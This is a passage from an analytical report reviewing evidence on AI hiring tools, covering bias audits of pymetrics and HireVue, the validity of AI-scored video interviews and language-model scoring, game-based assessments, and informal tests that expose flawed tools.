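Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's blog, explains the decision to drop visual analysis mainly in terms of prediction. HireVue's research had found that, for most jobs, visual analysis was much less closely related to performance than other parts of the assessment. Language analysis had improved so much that non-verbal data added no significant predictive power. ORCAA's report also cites concerns that the analysis made candidates uncomfortable and that the system would disproportionately flag people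 with head or face coverings for human review.

HireVue said its own validity research led it to drop facial analysis, the most criticized part of its product, because facial analysis added little to language analysis. A bias audit could not have produced that finding. The finding does not show that facial analysis is invalid on its own, and HireVue did not say that it was.

### An audit that did look at validity

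HireVue (2021) also published an October 2020 audit by Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist. Landers compared HireVue's practices with the Uniform Guidelines and the two main professional standards. He spent about 18 hours attending meetings and reviewing documents, took the video interview and played the games himself, and had 983 pages of material from the company. He concluded that HireVue's claims were "generally justified" and found no weakness that critically undermined its approach.

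The Northeastern team and ORCAA had left out this kind of question. Landers reported, for instance, that HireVue had not validated a game called Pulse against any existing measure of impulse control, the trait it was supposed to measure. He also thought that one personality score might reflect extraversion more than emotional stability. Neither problem would necessarily affect selection rates. The evidence for HireVue's interviews should be examined separately, because Landers relied on the company's own studies and documents and warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he received.

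Landers also explained why he learned so little from HireVue's good impact ratios. He wrote that the company practised "quite literal removal of adverse impact", so he was not surprised that little remained. Pymetrics's software likewise rejects any model that fails the four-fifths rule on its reference sample, so a test on that sample can confirm only that the software works as designed.

### Is a clearly stated scope enough?

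The auditors' best defence is that they said exactly what they had done. The executive summary of the Northeastern report states that the team did not investigate whether the games measure human capabilities or job performance, and the next page says that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the limitations. It would have been worse for computer scientists to give an opinion on psychological measurement without training in it, and a reliable answer to a narrow question is more useful than a vague endorsement of the whole product. Wilson and colleagues also argue that the audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had already documented practices that outsiders could evaluate objectively.

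Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, a group that trains AI auditors, thought that without common standards the reports on pymetrics and HireVue were "a consulting gig" rather than audits (HR Brew, 2022). That seems too harsh on the Northeastern team, which tested the code itself and kept its methods secret from the client. The criticism is more accurate for ORCAA, which worked through the problems with HireVue and relied on the company to say what it had fixed.

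The audit's scope is harder to defend under the auditors' own definition of an audit. *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about Wilson's work, says that an audit should establish whether a system's "purported functionality" matches its implementation. The audit thoroughly tested pymetrics' claim that its models avoided adverse impact. It did not test the company's claim to find the applicants with the greatest potential, which is the reason an employer would pay for the product. MIT Technology Review's *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There's No Easy Fix* (2021) similarly warned that audits may be unable to verify that a tool picks the best candidates.

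pymetrics planned to give the auditors' report to its clients. A hiring manager who hears that a university team examined the source code and passed the product may well assume, mistakenly, that someone checked whether it works. ORCAA's phrase "work as advertised" could mislead clients in the same way if it is quoted without the rest of the sentence. Neither the auditors nor their critics surveyed clients, so how often clients made this mistake is unknown. Vendors did not always encourage it. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli described the audit as a check that the tests did not produce a disparate impact on race or gender, which is accurate.

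On balance, the defence excuses the auditors more than the companies. Wilson and colleagues could reasonably decline to judge the games, but pymetrics could have hired someone else to judge them, as HireVue hired Landers. Later audits of the platform still concentrated on bias. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), prepared for New York's law, presents its findings under disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. BABL AI (2025) gave an opinion on the company's claims about bias testing for what appears to be the same platform under a new name.

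pymetrics did have some evidence about its games. Wilson and colleagues mention a confidential presentation of validation results, which the company showed them and which they urged it to publish. They also suggested larger studies using the performance data that pymetrics was already collecting from its clients. Such studies could have tested whether the people its models recommended went on to do the job better than the people they did not.

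## How valid are AI-scored video interviews?

Some automated video interviews predict job performance modestly well, though probably a little less well than structured interviews scored by people. The best published evidence is for HireVue's newer models, which score only a transcript of what the applicant says. Evidence for scoring personality from recorded interviews is mixed, and evidence for reading anything useful from faces is weak.

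### From recording to score

The applicant reads a question on a screen and records an answer, with no interviewer present. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) describes how HireVue scores these recordings. Applicants usually answered five or six questions and spoke for about a minute and three-quarters on each. A speech recognition program transcribed the answers, and a language model turned each one into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. HireVue's software also recorded which words the applicant used. Other systems also measure features of the voice, such as pitch, loudness and speed, and of the face, such as head position and the movement of individual muscles.

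A developer then has to decide what to predict from these measurements. HireVue wanted scores for 15 competencies, broad work-related abilities such as problem solving, dependability and adaptability. It hired and trained 30 people, and at least two of them rated each answer on a five-point scale from "Novice" to "Expert". For adaptability, raters were meant to place an applicant near the bottom for worrying about the extra effort a change would involve, and at the top for inspiring others to embrace it. For each competency, the company then fitted a model that computes a weighted sum of the measurements, with the weights chosen to match the human ratings as closely as possible.

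### What the ratings can and cannot teach a model

A model trained this way predicts the ratings, so its scores can measure only what the ratings measure. In Hickman and colleagues' mock interviews, people's ratings of their own extraversion correlated at only 0.33 on average with the ratings by observers who watched their videos. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.09. Even perfect predictions of the observers' conscientiousness ratings would therefore reveal almost nothing about how conscientious the interviewees thought they were.

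Some targets are also much easier to predict than others. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared ways of scoring people's answers to open-ended questions about themselves. Models trained to predict raters' judgments of the answers produced scores that correlated with those judgments at 0.83 on average, which is unsurprising because the raters and the models had the same text. A vendor that advertises high agreement with human raters may have chosen an easy target.

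High agreement with raters also says surprisingly little about job performance. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.66 with raters' scores, which in turn correlate at 0.32 with performance. The possible correlations between the model's scores and performance are

0.66 × 0.32 ± √[(1 − 0.66²)(1 − 0.32²)]

which is anywhere from −0.50 to 0.92. The middle of this range, 0.21, is what one would expect if the model knew nothing about performance beyond what it learned from the raters. That is a sensible guess, but an employer still has to check it. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study of a job simulation with spoken answers, found correlations of 0.66 to 0.74 between computer and human scores. The computer scores' correlations with supervisors' ratings of performance were only 0.08 to 0.21 before correction.

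A developer could instead train the model on job performance data. Hickman and colleagues warn that such a model would inherit any bias in those data, for example if supervisors underrate some groups.

### Personality scores from mock interviews

Hickman and colleagues trained models to predict both self-ratings and observers' ratings of personality. Their three samples contained 1,073 people: 324 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and two groups of 432 and 317 students. Each sample answered different questions on video. Most participants rated themselves on the "Big Five" personality traits, and at least three trained observers watched each video and rated the same traits. The researchers call the observers' ratings "interviewer ratings", although nobody conducted a live interview. The models based their predictions on participants' words, voices and faces.

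The table shows the average correlation between a model's scores and the kind of rating it was trained on, for new people in the same sample and for people in the other samples. The last column comes from another 99 students who did the same interview twice, an average of about 16 days apart.

| Training target | Agreement, same sample | Agreement, other samples | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
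| Self-ratings | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Interviewer ratings | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The models trained on self-ratings did not produce valid scores. For example, their scores for emotional stability were reliable, with a test–retest correlation of 0.76, but correlated at only 0.10 with self-rated emotional stability in new samples.

The models trained on interviewer ratings did much better, and most of their accuracy carried over to new questions. This gives some support to vendors' practice of letting employers write their own questions. However, these are averages, and the results differed greatly between traits.

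| Trait | Agreement with interviewers, same sample | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

For the last column, the researchers scored one interview with one model and the other interview with a model trained on a different sample. If both models measured the same trait, the scores should agree. They did for extraversion, but for emotional stability the correlation was almost zero, so a person's score depended mainly on which model was used and which interview it scored.

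The models relied on cues that seem reasonable. In every sample, people got higher extraversion scores if they talked more, louder and faster, and if their smiling varied more. Longer answers and longer words raised conscientiousness scores. Answer and word length might also reflect education or fluency in English, which would matter if an employer rejected people for low conscientiousness scores.

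In its plain-language summary of the study, SIOP recommends that developers concentrate on visible traits "such as agreeableness and extraversion". The results support this for extraversion but not for agreeableness, which had some of the weakest results. SIOP also says that the scores "often" improved predictions of academic results beyond what the human ratings provided. The researchers made 20 such comparisons, and four were statistically significant at the 5% level, two for high school grades and two for the maths section of the SAT, a college admissions test. Four is more than the one expected by chance, but none concerned college grades. The study did not measure job performance, as SIOP points out, and its participants were not competing for jobs.

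### Real applicants at five employers

HireVue's study fills both of these gaps. Four of its five authors worked for the company, so it deserves a closer look than an independent study would, but it is by far the most relevant evidence for employers. Liff and colleagues trained their models only on the words in real applicants' answers.

The software's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 on average. The raters' averaged scores also had a reliability of 0.66, so the software agreed with a small panel of raters roughly as well as a second panel would have. Some applicants answered questions on the same competency twice, about six weeks apart on average, usually because they had applied for another job or reapplied for the same one. Their two scores correlated at 0.72.

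Five employers then supplied performance data. The confidence intervals here are calculated from the published correlations and sample sizes.

| Job | Measure of performance | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.39 |
| Retail call centre | Quality score from supervisors and customers | 165 | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
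| Insurance customer service | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Maintenance, manufacturing | Supervisor rating | 292 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Insurance customer service | Supervisor rating | 180 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.36 |

The weighted average is 0.24, and every interval excludes zero. Four of the five studies tested applicants rather than current staff. The measures also vary, so the result does not depend on supervisors' preference for articulate people.

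The comparable correlation for human-scored structured interviews is 0.32. Sackett and colleagues' estimate of 0.42, given earlier, includes corrections that Liff and colleagues did not make. With a correlation of 0.24, about 58% of applicants in the top half of scorers would also be in the top half of performers, compared with 60% at 0.32. This is a small loss for an employer that would otherwise pay people to watch thousands of recordings. But the 0.32 comes from other interviews for other jobs. People did not rate the same interviews at these five employers, so the study cannot show whether human raters would have done better.

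Liff and colleagues conclude that the scores predict performance "across a wide variety of jobs and industries". That is too strong, because four of the five samples came from call centres, where talking well is much of the work. A text-based interview score might be less useful for choosing accountants or electricians. The researchers did not preregister their analyses, and it would be better if someone outside the company chose which clients to study.

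In the training data, average scores for different sexes, age groups and races differed by at most 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. HireVue had trained the models with a penalty for group differences, which two psychologists set by weighing those differences against accuracy, so the result mainly shows that the penalty worked. The company also had to guess the training applicants' race from images. The software it used was right 87% of the time, and wrong guesses would usually make real differences look smaller.

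At the employers with demographic data, the largest gap between groups was 0.20 standard deviations. Assuming again that each group's scores follow a bell curve, that gap gives an impact ratio of 0.84 when half of the higher-scoring group pass and 0.74 when only its top 20% pass. The tool could therefore fail the four-fifths rule at a strict pass mark.

### Does HireVue measure 15 different things?

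AI-scored video interviews are probably not valid, because their scores have weak discriminant validity. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average. If every pair of scores had exactly this correlation, a single overall score would account for about 61% of the variation in all 15 scores.

Liff and colleagues compare the 0.58 correlation between scores for different competencies with the 0.66 agreement between software and human ratings of the same competency. The agreement was significantly higher for 13 of the 15 competencies, which they count as evidence that the competencies are distinct. But in a sample of thousands, even a small difference can be statistically significant. A composure score predicts an applicant's other scores nearly as well as it predicts how a person would rate their composure. Communication scores correlated more strongly with the other competencies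 (0.74) than with human ratings of communication (0.66).

Some overlap is natural, since a dependable employee may also be good at following safety rules. The way HireVue built the models probably added to it. The company used a language model to turn answers into numbers, after first training it to predict ratings of communication. All 15 scoring models used those numbers, so each may partly measure how well the applicant communicates. Human interviewers have a similar problem. Liff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human ratings of different attributes agreed more closely than two ratings of the same attribute.

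An employer that adds up the scores to decide whom to interview doesn't need them to be distinct, but one that rejects someone for low composure, or coaches a new employee on their lowest score, is relying on differences between scores that may be mostly noise. The five performance studies also used only nine of the competencies, so there was no evidence from job performance for the other six, which include compassion, negotiation and willingness to learn.

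### Cognitive ability

Cognitive tests predict performance to some extent, so a vendor might try to estimate cognitive ability from an interview instead of testing applicants. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained models on two samples of mock interviews to predict general mental ability, verbal ability and "intellect", meaning how intelligent a person seems to strangers. What people said best predicted all three. Adding voice or facial behaviour did not improve the predictions, and the researchers suggest leaving both out.

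Their models of observer-rated intellect agreed with other measures of ability, and predicted outcomes, better than the observers' own ratings did. A model can outperform the people it learned from because it applies the same weights to everyone, while people are inconsistent. However, discriminant validity was limited because the three models picked up much the same behaviour, so it would be risky to treat their scores as three separate abilities.

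*Better job application systems* (2025) also describes a prototype that estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews. It recommends using cues that are hard to fake and training the tool on validated test results rather than impressions. Such a tool might also reproduce the large group gaps in cognitive test scores, in which case a more accurate version would do worse in a bias audit.

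### Interviews scored by general-purpose language models

An employer can now ask a language model to score a transcript without first training it on human ratings. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark that pairs confident and hesitant versions of the same answers, for example, uses a prompt that tells the model to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth". The prompt's criteria then define a good answer in place of human ratings, but someone still has to check whether people who give such answers do the job well.

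Most of the evidence so far is about how closely AI scores agree with people's scores. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) found that scores from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed closely with those of human resources managers on qualities such as fluency, politeness and relevance. Both models are now well out of date, and scores from newer ones may agree even more closely.

Newer models do not necessarily use a rating scale well, though. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings that nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave to behavioural interview answers. The five-point scale worked more like a two-point one, with 2.03 "effective categories". This measure would be five if a scorer used every point equally often and one if it always gave the same rating. The preprint also reports that repeated ratings were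 unreliable. Both results would be less worrying if the answers were all about equally good, because there would be few real differences to detect. An employer could cheaply reduce the random variation by averaging several ratings of each answer, but this would not remove a model's consistent errors.

It is unclear whether general-purpose models beat specially trained ones. In a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, Couvillion (2025) found that a language model's scores for workplace competencies had better convergent and discriminant validity than those of a trained predictive model, and added more to the prediction of outcomes. The university has embargoed the full text for five years, so employers cannot examine the evidence. For self-reported personality, however, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that language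 models without special training did worst, although even their scores had some validity.

Applicants can now read out answers written by a chatbot, and a text-only scorer might rate them highly. If many applicants do this, older validity figures could overstate how well the scores work today. HireVue's researchers first presented part of their work in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Hickman and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether people could fake automated interviews.

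### Faces and backgrounds

A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that emotions cannot be reliably read from faces, because people who feel the same emotion often move their faces differently and the same movement can accompany several emotions. Suppose 5% of applicants are angry, 30% of angry applicants scowl, and 10% of the other applicants also scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating. Then only about 14% of the applicants who scowl would be angry. Hickman and colleagues add that interviews pressure people to look calm when they are stressed, so they gave their models raw facial muscle movements rather than software's guesses about emotions.

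Facial movements made up 28% of the total weight in the study's extraversion models but only 9% for conscientiousness. For the other three traits, words made up more than 80% of the weight. But the models learned to predict ratings from observers who could see the faces. If observers think that people who smile are outgoing, a model will learn to treat smiling as a sign of extraversion, whether or not the observers are right.

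Liff and colleagues left out faces and voices. They cite research in which adding non-verbal behaviour widened group differences, and other work showing that some facial analysis is less accurate for people with darker skin. HireVue's own finding that visual analysis added little to language analysis, and the 2025 results on cognitive ability, also support this choice. Faces may still contain information about job performance, but a vendor that analyses them needs unusually good evidence that doing so improves on using the transcript alone.

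Video scores can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the person. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the Munich company Retorio that inferred personality from short videos. The scores changed when an actress wore glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf appeared in the background. The same year, the reporter Hilke Schellmann tested a tool from the vendor MyInterview for MIT Technology Review by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud instead of answering its questions in English. The tool rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist who worked with MyInterview said the software had used Schellmann's intonation.

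These informal tests used only a few recordings, so they don't show how well the tools predicted performance across many applicants, and the products may have changed since. But a personality score should not depend on a bookshelf, so the first test is good evidence that part of Retorio's score had nothing to do with personality. Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues point out in *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* that people often record interviews at home, where their surroundings may reveal personal or legally protected characteristics. The look of the room can't affect a text-only model, but a bad microphone or an unfamiliar accent can still produce a bad transcript.

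### Which uses have support?

The evidence supports using the sum of HireVue's text-based scores as an early screen for call centre jobs, and perhaps for similar work that involves a lot of talking. An employer filling a different kind of role would need its own study, or one of a very similar job.

Models trained on observers' ratings can reproduce impressions of extraversion and, less accurately, conscientiousness. This might be enough for interview practice, where applicants want to know how they come across. Using the scores to reject people would require evidence based on job performance data, which Hickman and colleagues did not collect. Their results are reasonably good evidence that models trained on self-ratings are invalid, at least when the models are built with similar methods and data from a few hundred people.

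HireVue has also defended its assessments by citing a century of research on structured interviews. That research supports asking every applicant the same job-related questions, but it does not show that a particular program scores the answers well. HireVue's own results likewise do not show that other vendors' programs do. In a paper published in 2024, Liff and colleagues knew of no earlier published study that compared automated interview scores with performance at work. As far as published research showed at the time, other companies' video products had not been tested against job performance, though some vendors may have had private evidence.

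Independent replication would help, but the field is small and close to industry. Virginia Tech's page for Louis Hickman, who led the two university studies described here, lists a visiting post at Amazon and a 2024 paper written with HireVue staff. Such collaborations let researchers study real applicants, which would be hard to do otherwise, but much of the best evidence then depends on companies' willingness to share their data.

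## How valid are game-based assessments?

Games can measure cognitive ability moderately well, and sometimes very well when researchers design them for it. The evidence that games can measure personality is mixed. Very few published studies have tested whether game scores predict performance at work, and most of these used small samples or asked people to rate their own performance.

### Three ways to turn play into a score

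Vendors use the word "game" for products that work differently. In a theory-driven game, the designers start with a construct, such as working memory, and invent tasks that should require it, such as repeating longer and longer sequences of lights. In a data-driven game, the developers record what players do and use an algorithm to find the behaviours that best predict some outcome. Pymetrics, for example, looked for what distinguished an employer's chosen staff from other players. The records are often trace data, a by-product of using a device. *You are what you click* gives the example of the place and time of each mouse click or finger tap. A gamified questionnaire keeps the usual questions, or something close to them, and adds a story, characters or points.

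| Kind of game | Evidence it most needs |
|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Scores agree with established tests of the construct and less with tests of other constructs, and the job requires the construct |
| Data-driven | The model predicts the outcome for people who were not in its training data, preferably for a reason that an expert can explain |
| Gamified questionnaire | People get much the same scores with and without the game features |

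Data-driven games especially need to be checked on new people, because a 20-minute game can yield hundreds of measurements, and some combination of them will match almost any outcome by chance.

### Agreement with personality questionnaires

Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso (2025), in *Convergent Validity of Game-Based Assessment*, pooled 18 studies that compared game scores with answers to personality questionnaires. They report an average correlation of 0.52, but this is an average of Fisher's z values, a transformed version of the correlation that meta-analysts use for averaging. Converted back, it is a correlation of about 0.47.

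The average is a poor guide to how valid any particular game is. Correlations in the 18 studies ranged from 0.10 to 0.80, and sampling error could not explain about 94% of the variation. Based on the published figures, the true correlation in a similar new study could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.79.

Some of this spread probably comes from combining unlike products. Two of the highest correlations, both 0.78, came from studies that used avatars to assess a risk factor for anxiety disorders, which has little to do with hiring. The average correlation was about 0.53 for gamified assessments and about 0.40 for full games, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding game features can also change what a questionnaire measures. One team turned a personality questionnaire into an interactive story, and the story's scores correlated at only 0.16 with a conventional questionnaire.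 An employer can therefore learn little about the story from research on the original questionnaire.

Fadillah and colleagues found no significant difference between theory-driven and data-driven designs, but they had only three data-driven studies, with correlations of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.78. The average correlation was about 0.33 in studies with more than 300 people and more than 0.50 in smaller ones. This difference could be chance, but we would expect it if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

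At least one of the 18 figures looks like a mistake. The meta-analysis lists a correlation of 0.475 for Nawaiam, a commercial game studied by Ramos-Villagrasa and Fernández-del-Río (2023). Their paper, *Predictive Validity, Applicant Reactions, and Influence of Personal Characteristics*, reports only one significant correlation between the game's scores and a Big Five questionnaire, 0.37 between sociability and extraversion. It also reports correlations of 0.45 and 0.50 between how people felt about playing the game and how they felt about taking the questionnaire, and these average 0.475. If the figure came from there, it has nothing to do with whether the game measures personality. Correcting it would lower the overall average only slightly.

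### What agreement can prove

Fadillah and colleagues warn that this kind of validation can be circular. A researcher validates a game against a questionnaire, which someone else validated against an older questionnaire, and so on, without anyone establishing that the first one measured the trait. This is awkward for vendors who sell games on the grounds that people flatter themselves in questionnaires, because a game that agreed perfectly with a questionnaire would reproduce the flattery. If the results disagreed, the game might be more accurate or it might measure nothing of interest, and an employer could not tell which from the correlation alone.

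Such results are hard to interpret, as a study of the commercial platform Behaveme shows. *Assessing Problem-Solving in HR Contexts* (Fornari, Cova et al., 2026) compared the platform's five-minute problem-solving game with a questionnaire about how well people think they solve problems. Among 72 computer science students, the correlation was −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.32 to 0.14. The researchers, who include the founder of the company that makes the game, conclude that the two methods "provide complementary information" rather than taking the result as a sign that the game lacks validity.

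They could be right, because confidence and skill differ. But a game that measured nothing useful would probably produce the same result. If vendors count agreement as validation and disagreement as extra information, no result can count against the game. The designers drew on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, and the Tower of Hanoi, a planning puzzle. Comparing the game with those would have been a much better test. The study doesn't show whether the game is valid.

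Good agreement with a questionnaire does not show that a game predicts job performance, just as good agreement with human ratings does not show that a video interview score does. Suppose a conscientiousness questionnaire correlates at 0.20 with performance, and a game correlates at 0.47 with the questionnaire. If the game is related to performance only through what it shares with the questionnaire, its correlation with performance will be 0.47 × 0.20, or about 0.09.

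### Games and cognitive ability

The evidence is better for cognitive ability, where researchers can compare a game with a test that has right and wrong answers. *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 807 correlations from 52 samples totaling about 6,100 adults. The average correlation between game and test scores was 0.30, or 0.45 after correction for unreliable scores. Games and tests overlap but are not interchangeable. Earlier research found higher correlations between paper and computer versions of ability tests, at 0.91, or 0.72 if the tests depended on speed.

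Agreement was closer when researchers used several ability tests (0.39) than when they used one (0.28), because a longer and broader set of tests gives a more reliable score. Using several games also seemed to help, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.29, but that difference disappeared when the researchers analysed the number of tests and the number of games together.

Games intended to measure cognitive ability did not correlate significantly better with ability tests than other games did, including commercial ones such as Tetris. Many games measure cognitive ability to some extent, which is useful for measuring that ability but a problem for measuring anything else. *Game-related assessments for personnel selection* (Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and Castro, 2022) describes a study in which Wu and colleagues built two games to measure aspects of conscientiousness. The games measured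 verbal ability and reasoning better than they measured personality. In another study, Auer and colleagues tried to predict both cognitive ability and conscientiousness from a game's trace data, and succeeded only with cognitive ability.

An employer that bought a game like Wu's to find conscientious staff would largely be giving applicants a reasoning test. It might then see the large score differences between groups that reasoning tests usually produce, and not understand why.

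Careful design can bring a game much closer to a conventional test. Richard Landers, who also audited HireVue, and his colleagues built Cognify, a set of short games based on a theory of intelligence. They used a statistical model to remove noise and anything specific to a single game or test. What the games had in common then correlated at 0.97 with what a set of ability tests had in common. Employers use the actual scores, from which nothing has been removed, so this figure is not comparable with the average of 0.30. It is strong evidence that the games depend on general cognitive ability, but weaker evidence that any one applicant's score is accurate.

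### HireVue's ability games

HireVue based the design of its games on theory and used data to work out how to score them. *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* (Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes two of the games, Numerosity and Shapedance. Three of the paper's four authors worked for HireVue. The researchers had 565 paid volunteers play the games and take a conventional ability test, then trained a model to predict the test scores from features such as the highest level a player reached. For people left out of each round of training, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.50. When 102 of the volunteers played again within four months, their scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.68.

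These results are decent, but the researchers did not test whether the scores predict job performance. They argue that decades of research on cognitive tests helps justify using the games, and cite a validity of 0.51 for those tests. If the games predict performance only through what they share with the test, their expected validity is 0.50 × 0.51, or about 0.26. With the newer estimates of 0.31 and 0.23 for cognitive tests, it falls to about 0.16 and 0.12.

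HireVue had added a penalty for group differences, as it had with its interview models, using data from 3,044 job applicants. In another 3,107 applicants, the impact ratios were acceptable when an employer rejected the bottom third. This is useful evidence that the penalty works for new people, although they came from the same pool of applications and the pass mark was lenient. Suppose 67% of the highest-scoring group pass and another group barely reaches an impact ratio of 0.80. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, raising the pass mark so that only 20% of the highest-scoring group pass would lower the ratio to about 0.58.

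The researchers acknowledge that the penalty's effect on predicting job performance is unclear.

### Do game scores predict performance at work?

In a 2022 review, Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues found 34 articles on games in hiring, 29 of them empirical. Most of the empirical studies used students, and more than half dealt with applicants' reactions. Much of the evidence on what game scores predict concerned academic results. Only two of the studies that compared game scores with job performance included workers, and both included few of them.

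The table shows the main published results for three named games.

| Game | People | Measure of performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognify | 633 students | Grades | Correlation of 0.16 |
| Cognify | 49 employees | Supervisors' ratings | Correlation of 0.29 |
| Owiwi, which presents workplace dilemmas as a story | A small group of workers | Their own ratings | Related to performance, but added nothing to tests of ability and personality |
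| Nawaiam | 182 students and alumni | Their own ratings | Improved on a personality questionnaire for one of four outcomes |

The supervisors' ratings for Cognify are the most relevant evidence because someone other than the player judged the work. With only 49 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.53, so the game could be nearly useless or better than most hiring methods. An inexpensive independent study of several hundred employees would settle this. The larger student sample is stronger evidence that the game predicts grades, but conventional ability tests predicted them better. Combining the game with the tests improved on the game alone but not on the tests alone.

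A related study of more than a thousand real applicants found a correlation of 0.18 between scores in a business simulation and performance at an assessment centre, where applicants do exercises that imitate parts of the job. The outcome was therefore another selection test rather than job performance.

The Nawaiam study covered four kinds of performance: core tasks, helping beyond one's duties, harmful behaviour, and adapting to change. Participants played the game for about 20 minutes, making decisions in a story about a flooded world. For three of the outcomes, adding the game scores to the personality questionnaire did not significantly improve prediction. For adaptability, it raised the share of variation explained by 10.7 percentage points, from 12.5% to 23.2%. Four random scores would have raised it by roughly two points in a sample of this size, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

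The performance measure is a more serious problem, because participants rated themselves on how effectively they dealt with unexpected events and similar problems. The game's assertiveness score was one of the best predictors of these ratings. Assertive people might adapt better, or they might just rate themselves higher. About 90% of the participants were undergraduates, and fewer than half had a job. The researchers did not check the prediction in a new sample, and they could not report the game's reliability because the company treated the scoring data as its intellectual property. They also had to leave out 38 other players whose style of play was too inconsistent for the game to classify, or who declined to try again. An employer would still have to decide what to do with such applicants.

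Ramos-Villagrasa and Fernández-del-Río acknowledge most of these problems and call the personality theory behind Nawaiam weak. Their result is a good reason to study the game with real employees and supervisors' ratings, but it is not enough to justify rejecting anyone.

### Which commercial games have published evidence?

Owiwi had the most published support of any game in the 2022 review, although its vendor had since added competencies without published evidence. The only evidence for Wasabi Waiter, another commercial game, concerned academic performance. No peer-reviewed study appears to have tested whether Behaveme's game or HireVue's two ability games predict job performance.

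On its website, pymetrics said that it carried out criterion-related validation, both with current employees and by following people over time. It showed some results to the Northeastern auditors in confidence, but the public cannot check the sample sizes, the performance measures or any studies that failed.

More recent research may not have filled this gap. *A Serious Game for Soft Skills Assessment in Human Resources* (2026) is another study of convergent validity. Such studies are much easier to run than studies of job performance, because a researcher can give students a game and a questionnaire in one afternoon.

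Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues concluded in 2022 that games did not offer enough advantages to recommend them over conventional methods, unless an employer particularly valued applicants' reactions. Applicants tend to like games, but the review also describes experiments in which calling a test a game was enough to improve people's reactions to it. An employer may therefore be able to get some of this benefit without replacing a test that works.

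### Gaming experience, age, devices and disability

An applicant who has played video games for years may do well in a hiring game because the controls feel familiar. Unless the job involves similar controls, this advantage makes the score less valid. The evidence on how much it matters is mixed. Some studies in the 2022 review found that education or experience with computers affected scores, while differences by age and sex were usually small. In the Nawaiam study, scores did not differ by age or gaming experience, but all the participants were between 18 and 30, so the result may not hold for much older applicants.

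A bias audit could easily miss an effect of gaming experience. Suppose regular players score 0.4 standard deviations higher than other people of equal ability, and 60% of men and 30% of women play regularly. The average gap between men and women is then only 0.12 standard deviations. If half the men pass, about 45% of women do, an impact ratio of 0.90. But if half the regular players pass, only about 34% of other people do, a ratio of 0.69, which an audit comparing only men and women would not calculate. To detect the problem, a researcher could compare the assessment scores of players and non-players who do equally well on a conventional test or on the job.

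The applicant's device can also affect scores. *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* cites research in which scores on the same ability test differed between computers and phones. Screen size and a slow connection could plausibly have larger effects in a fast game. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning people to devices. If the scores differ, the employer should have everyone use the same kind of device or adjust scores for the difference.

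There is very little evidence on how well game-based assessments work for applicants with disabilities. HireVue's games have a fixed playing time, and Leutner and colleagues point out that an applicant can make no mistakes and still be too slow to play many levels, as someone with a hand tremor might be. The researchers left out applicants who had asked for accommodations or a different assessment, so their validity and fairness results do not cover the people most likely to have this problem. They recommend further tests that include neurodiverse applicants. New York's bias audit would not provide this evidence, because it compares applicants only by sex, race and ethnicity.

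## Can simple tests expose a tool that a bias audit would pass?

Simple tests can expose a tool that would pass a bias audit, at least when the tool is bad enough. An outsider with no data on job performance can change an application and see what happens to the score. Some changes, such as saving a résumé as a different type of file, should make no difference, while others, such as sending an accountant's résumé for a nursing job, should make a large one. A tool that badly fails either kind of test is unfit for that use, whatever its impact ratios, but one that passes both could still predict job performance poorly.

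The journalists who tried out video tools with a bookshelf and a German Wikipedia article were running informal versions of these two tests. An auditor needs both because they catch different tools. A tool that draws a new random number for every application fails the first test, while one that gives everyone a score of 92 passes the first and fails the second. Both tools would usually pass a bias audit, since neither tends to score one group higher than another.

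### Changing what should not matter

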